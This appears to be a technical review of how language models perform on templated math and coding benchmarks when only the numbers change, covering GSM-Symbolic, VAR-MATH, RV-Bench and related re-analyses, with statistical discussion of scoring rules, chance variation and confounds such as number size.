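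A mixed model handles unequal numbers of instances easily, and it can include other groupings, such as several models answering the same questions. But the basic version assumes that new numbers shift the log-odds of every template equally. If some templates are sensitive to their numbers and others are not, the tester has to let *b* vary between templates too, or the standard error for the average effect will be too small. A normal distribution also fits the templates' log-odds poorly when models solve most templates either always or never, because a success rate of 100% has infinite log-odds. Clustered standard errors do not require the log-odds to be normally distributed.

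### Loose and strict scores

So far, the score has been the average over all instances. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) call this the *loose* score in *VAR-MATH*, a templated version of three competition mathematics tests. They recommend a *strict* score instead, which gives credit for a template only if the model solves every instance of it in the test. The model that solved 10, 10, 8 and 4 out of ten instances of four templates has a loose score of 80% and a strict score of 50%.

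The argument for the strict rule is that someone who understands a method can use it with any suitable numbers. The rule also makes guessing almost useless. A model that guesses right one time in ten earns a loose score of 10%, but it will guess all five instances of a template correctly only once in 100,000 tries on average.

The strict score depends heavily on the number of instances, however, and on how a model's mistakes fall. The next table shows the expected strict score of a model that solves 80% of instances. (For the middle row, the accuracies of the templates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions.)

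| Correlation between instances of a template | 1 instance | 5 instances | 50 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: every template has an accuracy of 80% | 80% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.5: some templates are much harder than others | 80% | 61% | 39% |
| 1: the model always solves 80% of templates and never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A strict score therefore can't be interpreted without the number of instances per template. Together with the loose score, it shows whether mistakes are concentrated in certain templates or spread across all of them. Models S and N both have a loose score of 60%, but with five instances per template their expected strict scores are 60% and 8% respectively.

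The strict score can be misleading. It makes model N look far worse than model S, although N's mistakes are easier to fix. It is also less precise than the loose score, because each template contributes only a 1 or a 0. In the middle row, with five instances of each of 100 templates, the strict score of 61% has a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with about 3.1 for the loose score.

### Functional MATH and the reasoning gap

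In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) built functional MATH, an early benchmark with a strict scoring rule, from the test set of the MATH dataset. For each problem they wrote three short programs, to choose the values, write the question and compute the answer. They converted 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems, enough to cover every problem that any of 13 leading models had solved in its original form. They then generated three complete sets of new questions, called snapshots.

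*Functional accuracy* is the share of the 5,000 problems that a model solves in the original form and in all three snapshots. The *reasoning gap* is the percentage by which functional accuracy falls short of accuracy on the originals. GPT-4 solved 1,299 originals (25.98%) and 541 problems in every form (10.82%), so its gap was (25.98 − 10.82) / 25.98 = 58.35%, the smallest among the models tested. The largest was 80.31%.

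Of the 541 problems GPT-4 solved in every form, 239 had nothing to vary, so their "new" versions were identical to the originals. Excluding those 239, GPT-4 solved 302 of 1,060 problems in every form, and the gap rises to about 72%.

Random slips create a gap between original and functional accuracy, although Srivastava and colleagues read a gap of 0 as true reasoning and a gap of 100 as pure memorisation. A model with a 90% chance of solving any problem, whatever its numbers, would have an original accuracy of 90% but a functional accuracy (all four forms correct) of 0.9⁴, or 66%, a gap of 27% relative to its original accuracy. With a 50% chance, the gap would be 88%. Functional accuracy can never exceed original accuracy, so the gap can't be negative even if the new numbers are easier.

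Random slips can't be the main cause here, though. With slips alone, the nine-in-ten model's gap would grow from 10% with one snapshot to 19% with two and 27% with three. But Srivastava and colleagues found that the gap almost reached its final size with one snapshot, rose slightly with two and hardly changed with three. So most of the lost problems were ones that a model solved with the original numbers and failed with nearly any others.

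Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would new numbers that made the problems harder. One original problem has two spinners, one numbered 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the other 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and asks for the chance that the product of two spins is an even two-digit number. Seven of the 20 possible pairs qualify. The program for new versions can choose numbers of up to five digits and ask for products of up to ten digits. It also sometimes puts extra numbers on the first spinner while the text still says that it has four sections, so some versions contradict themselves. GPT-4 solved the original but answered "NO SOLUTION" on every snapshot, which Srivastava and colleagues took to mean that its original answer was spurious.

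Another problem gives fairer evidence because the method and arithmetic barely change between versions. It asks for the probability that the two E's in a random arrangement of the letters of SIXTEEN are not next to each other. For a word of *n* letters with two E's, the answer is (*n* − 2)/*n*, here 5/7. The new versions replace SIXTEEN with a random string of 6 to 16 letters, so the solver also has to count the letters of an unfamiliar string. GPT-4 solved one of three new versions.

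Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompting to shrink the gap between the original problems and the new versions. They gave the models solved examples but did not ask for written reasoning, which limited GPT-4 so much that it scored 26% on the originals. Written steps help most when the arithmetic is long, so they would probably have helped more on the new versions.

### The drops in VAR-MATH

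Yao and colleagues applied the strict rule to harder material, the American competition tests AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25. They turned 37 of the 40 AMC23 problems, 24 of the 30 AIME24 problems and 25 of the 30 AIME25 problems into templates, and gave each template up to five instances. One original problem asks for the area of the region where ||*x*| − 1| + ||*y*| − 1| ≤ 1, which is 8. The template replaces each 1 with *a*, and the area becomes 8*a*². They apparently kept the original version of each AIME problem they could not vary, since the published totals of 126 questions for AIME24 and 130 for AIME25 equal five instances of every template plus one copy of every other problem.

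Yao and colleagues report that, under the strict rule, scores on the templated versions fell by 47.9%, 58.8% and 72.9% on average across six models with 7 billion parameters. They present this as evidence that some models trained by reinforcement learning rely on superficial patterns. The table shows some of the AMC23 scores in per cent.

| Model | Original | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
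| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 96.4 |

Light-R1 lost 23.7 points under the strict rule but only 2.8 under the loose one, so almost all of the larger drop comes from how the score is computed. The strict rule compares one attempt at the original problem with up to five attempts at its versions, all of which must succeed. A fair comparison under the strict rule would also ask the original problem five times and require five correct answers.

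Averaging the loose drops of the same six models gives a different picture from the headline.

| Average fall from the original score | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 48% | 59% | 73% |
| Loose rule | 15% | 16% | 14% |

The strict drops are larger on harder tests, which suggests that models are more fragile there, but the loose drops are about equal. The strict rule produces this trend even when changing the numbers in a problem doesn't affect how likely a model is to solve it. A model that solves each version independently with probability *q* loses a share 1 − *q*⁴ of its score when it has to solve all five versions, which is 34% if *q* is 0.9 and 94% if *q* is 0.5.

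Qwen2.5-MATH-7B is different because its score fell from 36.9 to 22.7 even under the loose rule, so the scoring can't explain the drop. The model may have memorised some of the original problems, as Yao and colleagues suggest, and the new numbers may also have been harder for it. The 14-point loss is equivalent to fewer than six problems out of 40, so a few templates could account for it. This is also the only one of the six models whose training didn't involve reinforcement learning. When it is excluded, the average drop on AMC23 is 39% under the strict rule and 10% under the loose one, so the loose results give only weak support to the claim about reinforcement learning.

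The uncertainties Yao and colleagues report do not show which drops are real. They asked each question several times, drew one answer at a time from these repeats and measured how much the score varied. For Light-R1's strict score, the spread is 4.6 points. This captures the randomness of the model's answers but treats the 40 problems as fixed. Under the two-stage model, the choice of problems adds a standard error of six or seven points to any estimate for competition problems in general. That choice matters less for the drop, because the original and new versions come from the same problems.

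Even a strict score fails to detect memorisation when every version of a problem has the same answer. An AMC23 problem asks for the acute angle between lines with slopes of 2 and 1/3, which is 45 degrees. The template uses the slopes *a* and (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*), with *a* equal to 1/3, 1/2 or 3/5, and the angle is always 45 degrees. A model that remembers "45" from the original problem passes all three versions.

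### Results grouped by template in Turbulence

Averages and strict scores don't show how a model's successes are spread across the instances of each template. *Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) tested models on programming and reported a separate score for each template. Its 60 templates each ask for a short Python function, such as one that sums all even integers from position *p*₁ to position *p*₂ of a list. Each template has 100 instances, and each model answered every instance five times. A program ran the returned code on prepared tests and compared its output with that of a correct solution on random inputs. A model's score on a template is the share of its 500 answers that pass.

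GPT-4 scored 84.8% with its *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, set to 0. It scored at least 90% on 48 of the 60 templates, below 10% on six, and in between on the other six. This spread implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 between answers to the same template. The standard error of the 84.8% is therefore about 4 points, whereas treating the 30,000 answers as unrelated would give 0.2 points.

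*The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, a longer study by Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, extended the test to 22 models and sorted each model's results on each template into one of four categories. The table shows how many of the 60 templates fell into each category for GPT-4o.

| Category | Meaning | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
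| Perfect success | All 500 answers correct | 26 | 13 |
| Stochastic failure | Some answers wrong, but every instance solved at least once in five tries | 10 | 26 |
| Inconsistent generalisation | Some answers correct, but at least one instance failed all five times | 21 | 19 |
| Perfect failure | No answer correct | 3 | 2 |

Repeating each question can separate a model's random errors from its trouble with particular numbers, which a strict score does not distinguish. Lowering the temperature mostly turned random errors into consistent success, but it barely changed the number of templates with at least one version that GPT-4o never solved.

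Programming problems have another advantage. A model usually only has to copy a number from the question into its code, so larger numbers rarely make the task harder. Two models failed on larger numbers in ways that harder arithmetic can't explain. In one case, the template asks for a function that adds the first *p* positive multiples of a given integer. A small version of CodeLlama wrote correct code all five times for *p* = 51 and wrong code all five times for *p* = 56. The wrong code added only the multiples among the numbers from 1 to 56. In the other case, Llama 3.1 405B had to count the blocks of a matrix that contain a given number of entries. It was right all five times for 107 entries and wrong all five times for 111, and one of the wrong programs counted only the nonzero entries.

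There are exceptions, because a number can affect how long a program runs. When asked to count the subsets of size 54, GPT-4 wrote code that lists every subset, which runs out of time or memory for sets of more than about 60 elements. The same code would have worked for subsets of size 2.

The category "inconsistent generalisation" also needs care, because one unlucky instance out of 100 is enough to put a template there. Suppose a model is equally likely to solve every instance of a template, so the numbers make no difference. The table shows how often the model would still fail at least one instance five times in a row.

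| Chance of solving any instance | Chance that the template counts as inconsistent generalisation |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 3% |
| 70% | 22% |
| 60% | 64% |
| 50% | 96% |

If a model succeeds on a template nine times in ten, an instance it fails on all five attempts is strong evidence of a problem with that instance's numbers, but the same result is almost no evidence if the model succeeds on the template only half the time. This reasoning assumes that the five answers are independent. At temperature 0 they are often nearly identical, so five failures are little more evidence than one.

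Honarvar and colleagues compared models using each model's 60 template scores rather than its 30,000 answers, which is the right choice for claims about programming tasks in general. But they used the Mann–Whitney test, which is meant for two independent samples. All the models answered the same templates, so a paired test would have been better at detecting small differences between them.

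## Do language models do worse when only the numbers change?

Most models released up to early 2025 did worse when only the numbers in a problem changed, typically by 5 to 10 percentage points. However, the strongest models of 2024 lost almost nothing on school arithmetic, and part of the loss elsewhere occurred because the new numbers made the sums harder. GSM-Symbolic is the best-documented case because two other teams have re-analysed it.

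### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on their 100 base problems and on the 50 tests generated from the templates, which gave each model 50 scores to compare with its score on the originals. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. They were given eight solved examples and wrote out their steps. The table shows the accuracy of six models in per cent. Every column except the first gives an average over the 50 tests.

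| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
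| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

With new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models scored lower than on the original problems. The average loss across all 25 was 5.1 points.

Scores also varied between tests, even though every test contained the same 100 structures. The gap between the best and worst scores was about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini and more than 12 for Gemma 2 9B.

The main set changes names and numbers together, so Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed each alone. When only the names changed, the average stayed close to the original score and the 50 results lay closer together. When only the numbers changed, the average fell and the results spread out more. Changing both lowered scores further. The researchers found even the variation from names troubling, since changing the names should not affect a pupil who understands the problem.

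They inferred from these results that the models do not reason formally, and suggested that a model instead matches a question and its solution steps to similar ones in its training data. They also suspected that the original problems had contaminated the training data, because models usually scored higher on those problems than on most of the 50 new tests.

Each added clause lowered accuracy by more than the one before, which seemed to support this reading. Training on longer problems did not fix the decline either. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 instances from 50 templates with one extra clause, its score on other templates of that length rose slightly, but its score on problems with two extra clauses fell.

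### How much spread chance produces

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that the variation between tests is no more than chance would produce. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving every question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). For Phi-3.5-mini, with *p* = 0.821, this is 3.8 points. The observed standard deviation was slightly lower, at 3.4 points, as expected if some templates are consistently harder than others. Fifty random draws with a standard deviation of 3.4 points usually span about 15 points, which is the range Mirzadeh and colleagues reported.

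The formula also predicts more spread on harder problems, since *p*(1 − *p*) grows as *p* falls towards one half. Ivanova and colleagues therefore rejected the claim that greater spread on longer problems shows that pattern matching becomes more difficult. Their explanation accounts for the direction of the increase but not its full size. For Gemma 2 9B Instruct, the formula predicts a rise from 4.1 points on the main set to 4.9 on problems with two more clauses, but the observed spread rose from 3.0 to 6.0.

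Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a true reasoner would not have a chance *p* of solving a problem. Like a child doing a school problem, it would solve every version if it understood the problem and none if it didn't. On that view, any variation in a model's success within a template counts against it. To avoid the effect of arithmetic, they looked at versions that changed only the names, and found that Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed such a version after solving the original.

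This shows that the model is less reliable than an ideal reasoner, which Ivanova and colleagues do not dispute. The spread alone can't show whether each failure came from a slip in addition or a wrong choice of steps.

### Whether the drop exceeds chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested each drop by comparing the 50 scores with the original score, which they treated as exact. Phi-3-mini, for example, scored 85.0 on the original questions and averaged 80.7 on the 50 tests, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The standard error of that average is only 0.4 points, so the 4.3-point drop looks very large by comparison.

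The original score comes from a single test of 100 questions. If the original numbers were another random draw, that score would be like a 51st test and could easily land 3 points from the average. Phi-3-mini's original score was about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and roughly one test in seven falls at least that far above or below it.

Ivanova and colleagues instead allowed for chance in both scores. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse with new numbers (Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1), one did significantly better (Llama 3 8B), and the other 21 showed no clear difference. They had no results for individual questions, so their test did not account for the old and new questions sharing templates. This made it more likely than a paired test to miss a real drop.

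They also compared the two scores across sets of seven models from different families. The decline was significant at the 5% level for the largest model of each family (*p* = 0.047) but not for the smallest (*p* = 0.078). Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, all the scores would fall together.

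Some of the published scores are also probably copies of others. In five pairs of related models, the basic version and the version trained to follow instructions have identical averages and standard deviations on the new questions, which would hardly ever happen with two different models. The pairs include Gemma 7B, which has the largest published drop, and Llama 3 8B, which has the only large gain.

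Długosz and colleagues avoided this problem in a rerun of 20 of the open models. They analysed the answers with a mixed model, which allows for differences in difficulty between templates, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling templates. The table shows the results for the four models that Ivanova and colleagues had singled out. A *p*-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the new numbers made no difference.

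| Model | Published change (points) | Change in the rerun (points) | *p*-value in the rerun | *p*-value corrected for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | −24.4 | −0.3 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | −11.5 | −8.5 | 0.025 | 0.432 |
| Phi-2 | −11.6 | −20.3 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B | +13.6 | −7.6 | 0.026 | 0.432 |

In the rerun, Gemma 7B's drop vanished and Llama 3 8B's gain became a loss. Długosz and colleagues suspected that the models' developers had since changed the published versions. Entries copied from the instruction-trained versions would explain the largest discrepancies more simply, because several of the doubtful published scores are close to what those versions scored in the rerun.

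Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop before correction for multiple comparisons, but only Phi-2 did after it. The correction is necessary because 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average even if no model is affected.

The other 19 models may still have been affected. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new questions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The correction is used to identify which individual models certainly did worse, and 100 templates are too few to do that for drops of this size. By Miller's formula, with Phi-3-mini's published spread, detecting a 5-point drop four times out of five would take about 280 templates.

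### Larger numbers in the new questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues intended the new numbers to be about as large as the old ones, but Ivanova and colleagues noticed that one template printed in Mirzadeh's paper could not have produced the problem it was based on. In that problem, a child has 62 toys, including 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings, and the rest are bouncy balls. The answer is 14 bouncy balls. The printed template allows only 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls. The original values should have failed the check that they meet the template's conditions, so either the check ignored the ranges or the printed template differs from the one used.

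Ivanova and colleagues tested the effect of larger numbers by asking two models to add pairs of numbers, as in "What is 147 + 562?" Both models made more mistakes as the number of digits grew. Extra carrying steps also lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy but had no clear effect on Phi-3.5-mini's.

They then estimated each model's chance of getting all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate fell 4.5 points, from 86.6% with ranges close to the original numbers to 82.1% with the printed ranges. Its published drop over all 100 problems was 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated drop was only 0.8 points.

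The 4.5-point figure comes from one template and probably overstates the effect. If Phi-3.5-mini failed 13% of problems with three small sums, it could hardly have solved 88% of the originals, where it also had to choose the right steps. Models probably add more reliably when they write out a solution than when they answer a bare question.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked every calculation in Gemma 2 9B Instruct's solutions, and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. They concluded that arithmetic could not explain the drops, especially on longer problems. But in a solution with four calculations, these rates give a 95.7% and a 93.4% chance of making no mistake, a difference of 2.3 points. The model's published drop was 7.9 points, so arithmetic could account for some of it but not most.

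To measure the shift in the numbers, Długosz and colleagues collected all the whole numbers written as digits in the old and new questions and compared the two distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between the two sets in the share of numbers that fall below any given size. The gap was 0.12, or 12 percentage points, and the new questions had the larger numbers. This difference in size is a *confound*, a second difference between two test sets that could explain a difference in scores.

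They then added number size to the mixed model, using the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. A question containing 50 and 200 scores 1.7 + 2.3 = 4.0. Larger numbers predicted more errors in four of the eight models with significant drops. When they controlled for size, the drop remained significant in four of the eight before correction for multiple tests, and only in Phi-2 after correction.

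After adjusting for number size, a drop may remain even if it is no longer statistically significant. In Phi-3.5-mini, new versions multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.33 before the adjustment and by 0.59 after it, so number size accounted for about half of the effect on the log-odds scale. In Gemma 7B Instruct the figure rose only from 0.50 to 0.58, and in Gemma 2 9B it fell slightly, from 0.43 to 0.40. Number size therefore explains some of the drop in some models. The measure of number size is crude, because it leaves out fractions and decimals and treats an awkward division like an easy one of the same length.

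*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) tests models by automatically changing a problem's numbers, keeping the solution steps and recalculating the answer. Scores on GSM8K were still sensitive to the change, while scores on shorter and more regular datasets were steadier. The paper attributes much of the fragility to arithmetic, especially with larger values, but notes that new numbers can also lead a model to choose the wrong steps.

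### Letting a computer do the sums

Długosz and colleagues also asked the eight models to write a short program for each problem and then ran it, so a model that chose the right steps could no longer lose the point through a wrong multiplication. They tried two ways of asking for code and two new ways of asking for written solutions. In prompts labelled "structured", the solved examples list the given quantities and the target before the calculation. The results for Phi-2, given in per cent, are the clearest.

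| Form of the solution | Original problems | New versions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, as in GSM-Symbolic | 60.0 | 39.7 | −20.3 |
| Written steps, reworded | 45.0 | 37.0 | −8.0 |
| Written steps, structured | 63.0 | 46.0 | −17.0 |
| Program | 63.0 | 66.6 | +3.6 |
| Program, structured | 66.0 | 63.8 | −2.2 |

Phi-2's programs solved about as many new versions as originals, so the model could evidently work out what to calculate in most of the new versions. Most of its initial 20-point drop therefore came from mistakes in the calculations. Długosz and colleagues also noticed that it gave no answer to many questions in the standard format, which suggests that the format caused some of the trouble.

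None of the eight models showed a significant drop with structured programs. With the simpler programs, only Phi-3.5-mini did (uncorrected *p* = 0.0495).

For most of the other models, the results with programs don't establish the cause of the drop, because it also shrank when the model still did the arithmetic itself. Gemma 2 9B lost 7.9 points in the standard format but only 0.8 with structured written steps. Długosz and colleagues took this as a sign that the model relied on patterns learned from the standard format, though they could not rule out a general sensitivity to how a question is laid out. They had also picked these eight models for their large drops, some of which were probably due to chance and would have shrunk in any second test.

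A model can also show no drop because it does badly on the original questions too. Llama 3 8B scored 55% on the original questions in the standard format. With structured written steps it scored 16%, often because it returned nothing. Its drop from the original to the new questions was smaller in that format, but its accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

Długosz and colleagues tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, all from the original GSM-Symbolic list, so their results provide little evidence about larger or more recent models.

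### Adding an irrelevant clause

The largest drops in GSM-Symbolic come from a variant called GSM-NoOp ("no operation"), which adds a statement to each question that should not affect the answer, such as that some kiwis are smaller than average. Phi-3-mini fell from 85% on the original problems to 18%. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop in all 25 models, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

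This variant changes more than the numbers, because the solver also has to decide whether the extra statement matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra statement. This did not help the stronger models they tested, but it helped some weaker ones a lot.

In one of the printed examples, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and paper for $19, and the question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291. The model o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is plainly a mistake because the question is about the current price. In another example, someone buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3 and plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if" this is the plan. The intended answer is $60,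 but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. This question is less clear, because a careful person might well wonder why it mentions the donation.

A rerun in March 2026 tested whether such ambiguity explains the drop. It used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and ten instances of each of the 100 templates. The original GSM-NoOp questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new irrelevant statement for each instance, and 945 were usable. When all 945 were included, the models lost about as much accuracy as the 2024 models had.

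GPT-5.5 then judged whether each statement was truly irrelevant, and kept only 117 of the 945. It kept one about a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, when the buyer wanted fewer, and rejected one about the goods being on sale for €12 last month. On the 117 remaining questions, the models scored at most about two points lower with the extra statement than without it, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

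The result makes it likely that unclear wording caused much of the original drop, but the audit may also have removed real failures. A statement that confuses one language model might look ambiguous to another, so filtering by a model's judgement tends to discard the questions that models get wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the same audit, it kept 36% of the statements instead of 12%, and the two models' classifications often differed. Human readers would be better judges of what a reasonable person would ignore. The rerun compared each question with the same templated question without the extra statement, so it does not test the effect of new numbers.

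### RV-Bench and harder mathematics

GSM-Symbolic covers only school arithmetic. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, built a templated benchmark called RV-Bench from harder material. Half of its 230 templates come from the MATH competition dataset, and half from programming exercises on the website LeetCode, which they rewrote as mathematics questions. Each template has five instances. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the 33 models.

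| Model | MATH: original | MATH: new numbers | LeetCode: original | LeetCode: new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 80.0 | 72.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.7 | 80.4 | 70.4 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 76.7 | 61.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 87.8 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 39.1 | 24.5 | 34.8 | 21.6 |

All 33 models, including the strongest reasoning models, did worse with new numbers on both halves, by about 10 points on average. On the MATH problems, weaker models tended to lose more. The drops are larger than in GSM-Symbolic.

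Hong and colleagues attribute the drop partly to contamination. They chose the LeetCode exercises because models were unlikely to have seen them as mathematics questions. If models were mainly relying on memory of the original problems, the drop should have been smaller on the LeetCode half, but the average was nearly the same on both, at 9.9 points on MATH and 9.8 on LeetCode. The LeetCode exercises are public, however, so a model may still have seen some of them in another form.

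Harder calculations are another possible cause. Hong and colleagues controlled the difficulty of new versions by hand, and report that models did not make significantly more computational errors on them. But in one of their examples, the new numbers make the calculation harder. The original problem has a right triangle with shorter sides 10 and 24, whose longest side is exactly 26, and the answer is 5/13. The new version has shorter sides 16 and 10. The steps are the same, but the longest side is now √356, about 18.87, and the stored answer is 0.85.

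RV-Bench compares a model's answer with the stored answer as strings of characters, so the exact value, 8/√89, would be marked wrong unless the marking program or the question's instructions allowed for it.

DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that a few templates account for much of the drop in accuracy. It solved all 115 original MATH problems but failed 43 of the 575 new versions. For seven problems, it solved at most one of the five new versions, so those seven account for at least 28 of the 43 failures. It solved at least 97% of the new versions of the other 108 problems.

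GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also each had exactly seven MATH problems on which they solved the original but at most one new version. If the seven are the same for every model, a fault in the templates or the marking is more likely than memorisation, because four models from three developers are unlikely to have memorised only the same few problems. Memorisation is more plausible if the problems differ between models.

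### Rare failures in newer models

Small models have become much more reliable at school problems, so a test of 50 instances per template often shows no failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 instances for each of nine GSM8K templates. They tested Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which they set to reason only briefly. For each instance they took the most common of several answers to reduce the effect of occasional slips.

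On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of instances (about one in 3,900) and Qwen2.5-Math failed 0.0614% (about one in 1,600). At these rates, each model would fail less than one of 1,319 similar problems on average, so a conventional test of that size could hardly distinguish the two models.

The failures were concentrated on certain numbers. In one template, a juggler has some balls, half of which are golf balls, and a given fraction of the golf balls are blue. The fraction was 2/7 in about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures. With 168 balls, the model correctly found 84 golf balls, then gave two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. This is an easy calculation, so the size of the numbers cannot explain the mistake.

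Qwen2.5-Math had a different weakness. One template gives the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water in a drink, and 86% of the model's failures on it came when the number of cups in the ratio was 1. The 1 led the model to treat a cup as 16 teaspoons and convert the units, although the question needs no conversion. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to analyse, so their examples come from those where the model failed more often.

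The claim that models lose about five points on school problems when the numbers change holds for small open models from 2024 and earlier, but not for GPT-4o or o1-mini. The evidence that one irrelevant clause causes a collapse in accuracy also comes mainly from older models, although the 2026 rerun found similar losses in Claude Opus 4.6 before the audit. On harder mathematics, RV-Bench documents drops in models up to early 2025. None of these experiments tested the strongest models released in the second half of 2026, so they don't show whether those models still lose accuracy on competition problems with new numbers.

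### Telling the causes apart

A lower score with new numbers can have at least five causes, and each predicts something different.

| Cause | What it predicts | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Only the published version is unusually easy for the model | A gap that remains with equally difficult new numbers and disappears with base problems written after the model's training |
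| Harder arithmetic | Errors increase with the difficulty of the sums | Wrong calculations in otherwise correct solutions, and no gap when a program does the arithmetic |
| Chance | The gap changes size or direction in another sample | New templates, and several attempts at the original questions as well as the new ones |
| Unclear text | Different models give the same "wrong" answer | People who disagree about the answer when they solve the question without seeing the key |
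| Dependence on familiar numbers | Certain values cause failures whatever their size | Tests of every allowed value, and of the failing values in other templates |

Contamination and dependence on familiar numbers are easy to confuse, because in both cases something in the training data helps the model. Contamination means that the training data included the whole problem, but a model can also benefit from familiar numbers in a problem it has never seen. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) also distinguishes knowing what value a written number stands for from calculating correctly with it. A model that treats 9.11 as greater than 9.9 fails at the first. A bare question such as "What is 2/7 of 84?" would help to show whether a model that fails the juggling problem cannot do the calculation or only fails to do it in that story.

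Natalia's problem, with 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, shows how the tests would work together. A tester could replace 48 with 46 and 52, which are about as easy to halve and add. If a model reliably solves the problem with 48 but reliably fails with 46 and 52, it has probably memorised the published problem. If it solves all three versions but fails with 4,736, the arithmetic is probably too hard, and using a program for the calculation should remove the failure. If it fails with 46 here and in unrelated templates, but not with 52, the number 46 itself is the cause. One wrong answer could be chance, so the tester would have to ask each question several times and repeat the comparison on many templates.

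## Are all versions of a problem equally hard, and which should be tested?

Two versions of a problem can need the same steps but differ in difficulty, as 4 × 30 and 11 × 85 do. People who write school and aptitude tests faced this issue long before language models existed, and they measure how hard each version is. Benchmark designers more often draw versions at random and average the results, although some now search for versions that a model fails.

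### Radicals, incidentals and item families

Test makers call a question an *item* and a template an *item model*. *Automatic item generation* means producing items from item models by computer. *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves, 2008) gives an example in which Ann pays $1,525 to plant a square lawn at $45 a square metre. The solver must find the length of a side, which is √(1,525/45), or about 5.8 metres. Changing the payment or the price gives new items that should be about as hard. If the lawn is circular, the solver must find the radius, which needs π and a different formula, so Gierl and colleagues expect the difficulty to differ.

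The psychologist S. H. Irvine called a feature that affects an item's difficulty a *radical*, and a feature that has no systematic effect on it an *incidental*. *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation* (Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden, 2011) gives the example of a statistics problem in which the need to apply Bayes' rule is a radical and the story is an incidental. Items with the same radicals form a *family* and are *clones* of one another.

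These terms sort features by their effect on difficulty, so they do not match the distinction between structure and numbers. A larger number can make a problem harder, and so be a radical, without changing the problem's structure. Nobody can tell which features of an item model are incidentals just by reading it. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a critical review of the field, therefore treats the claim that clones are equally difficult as a hypothesis.

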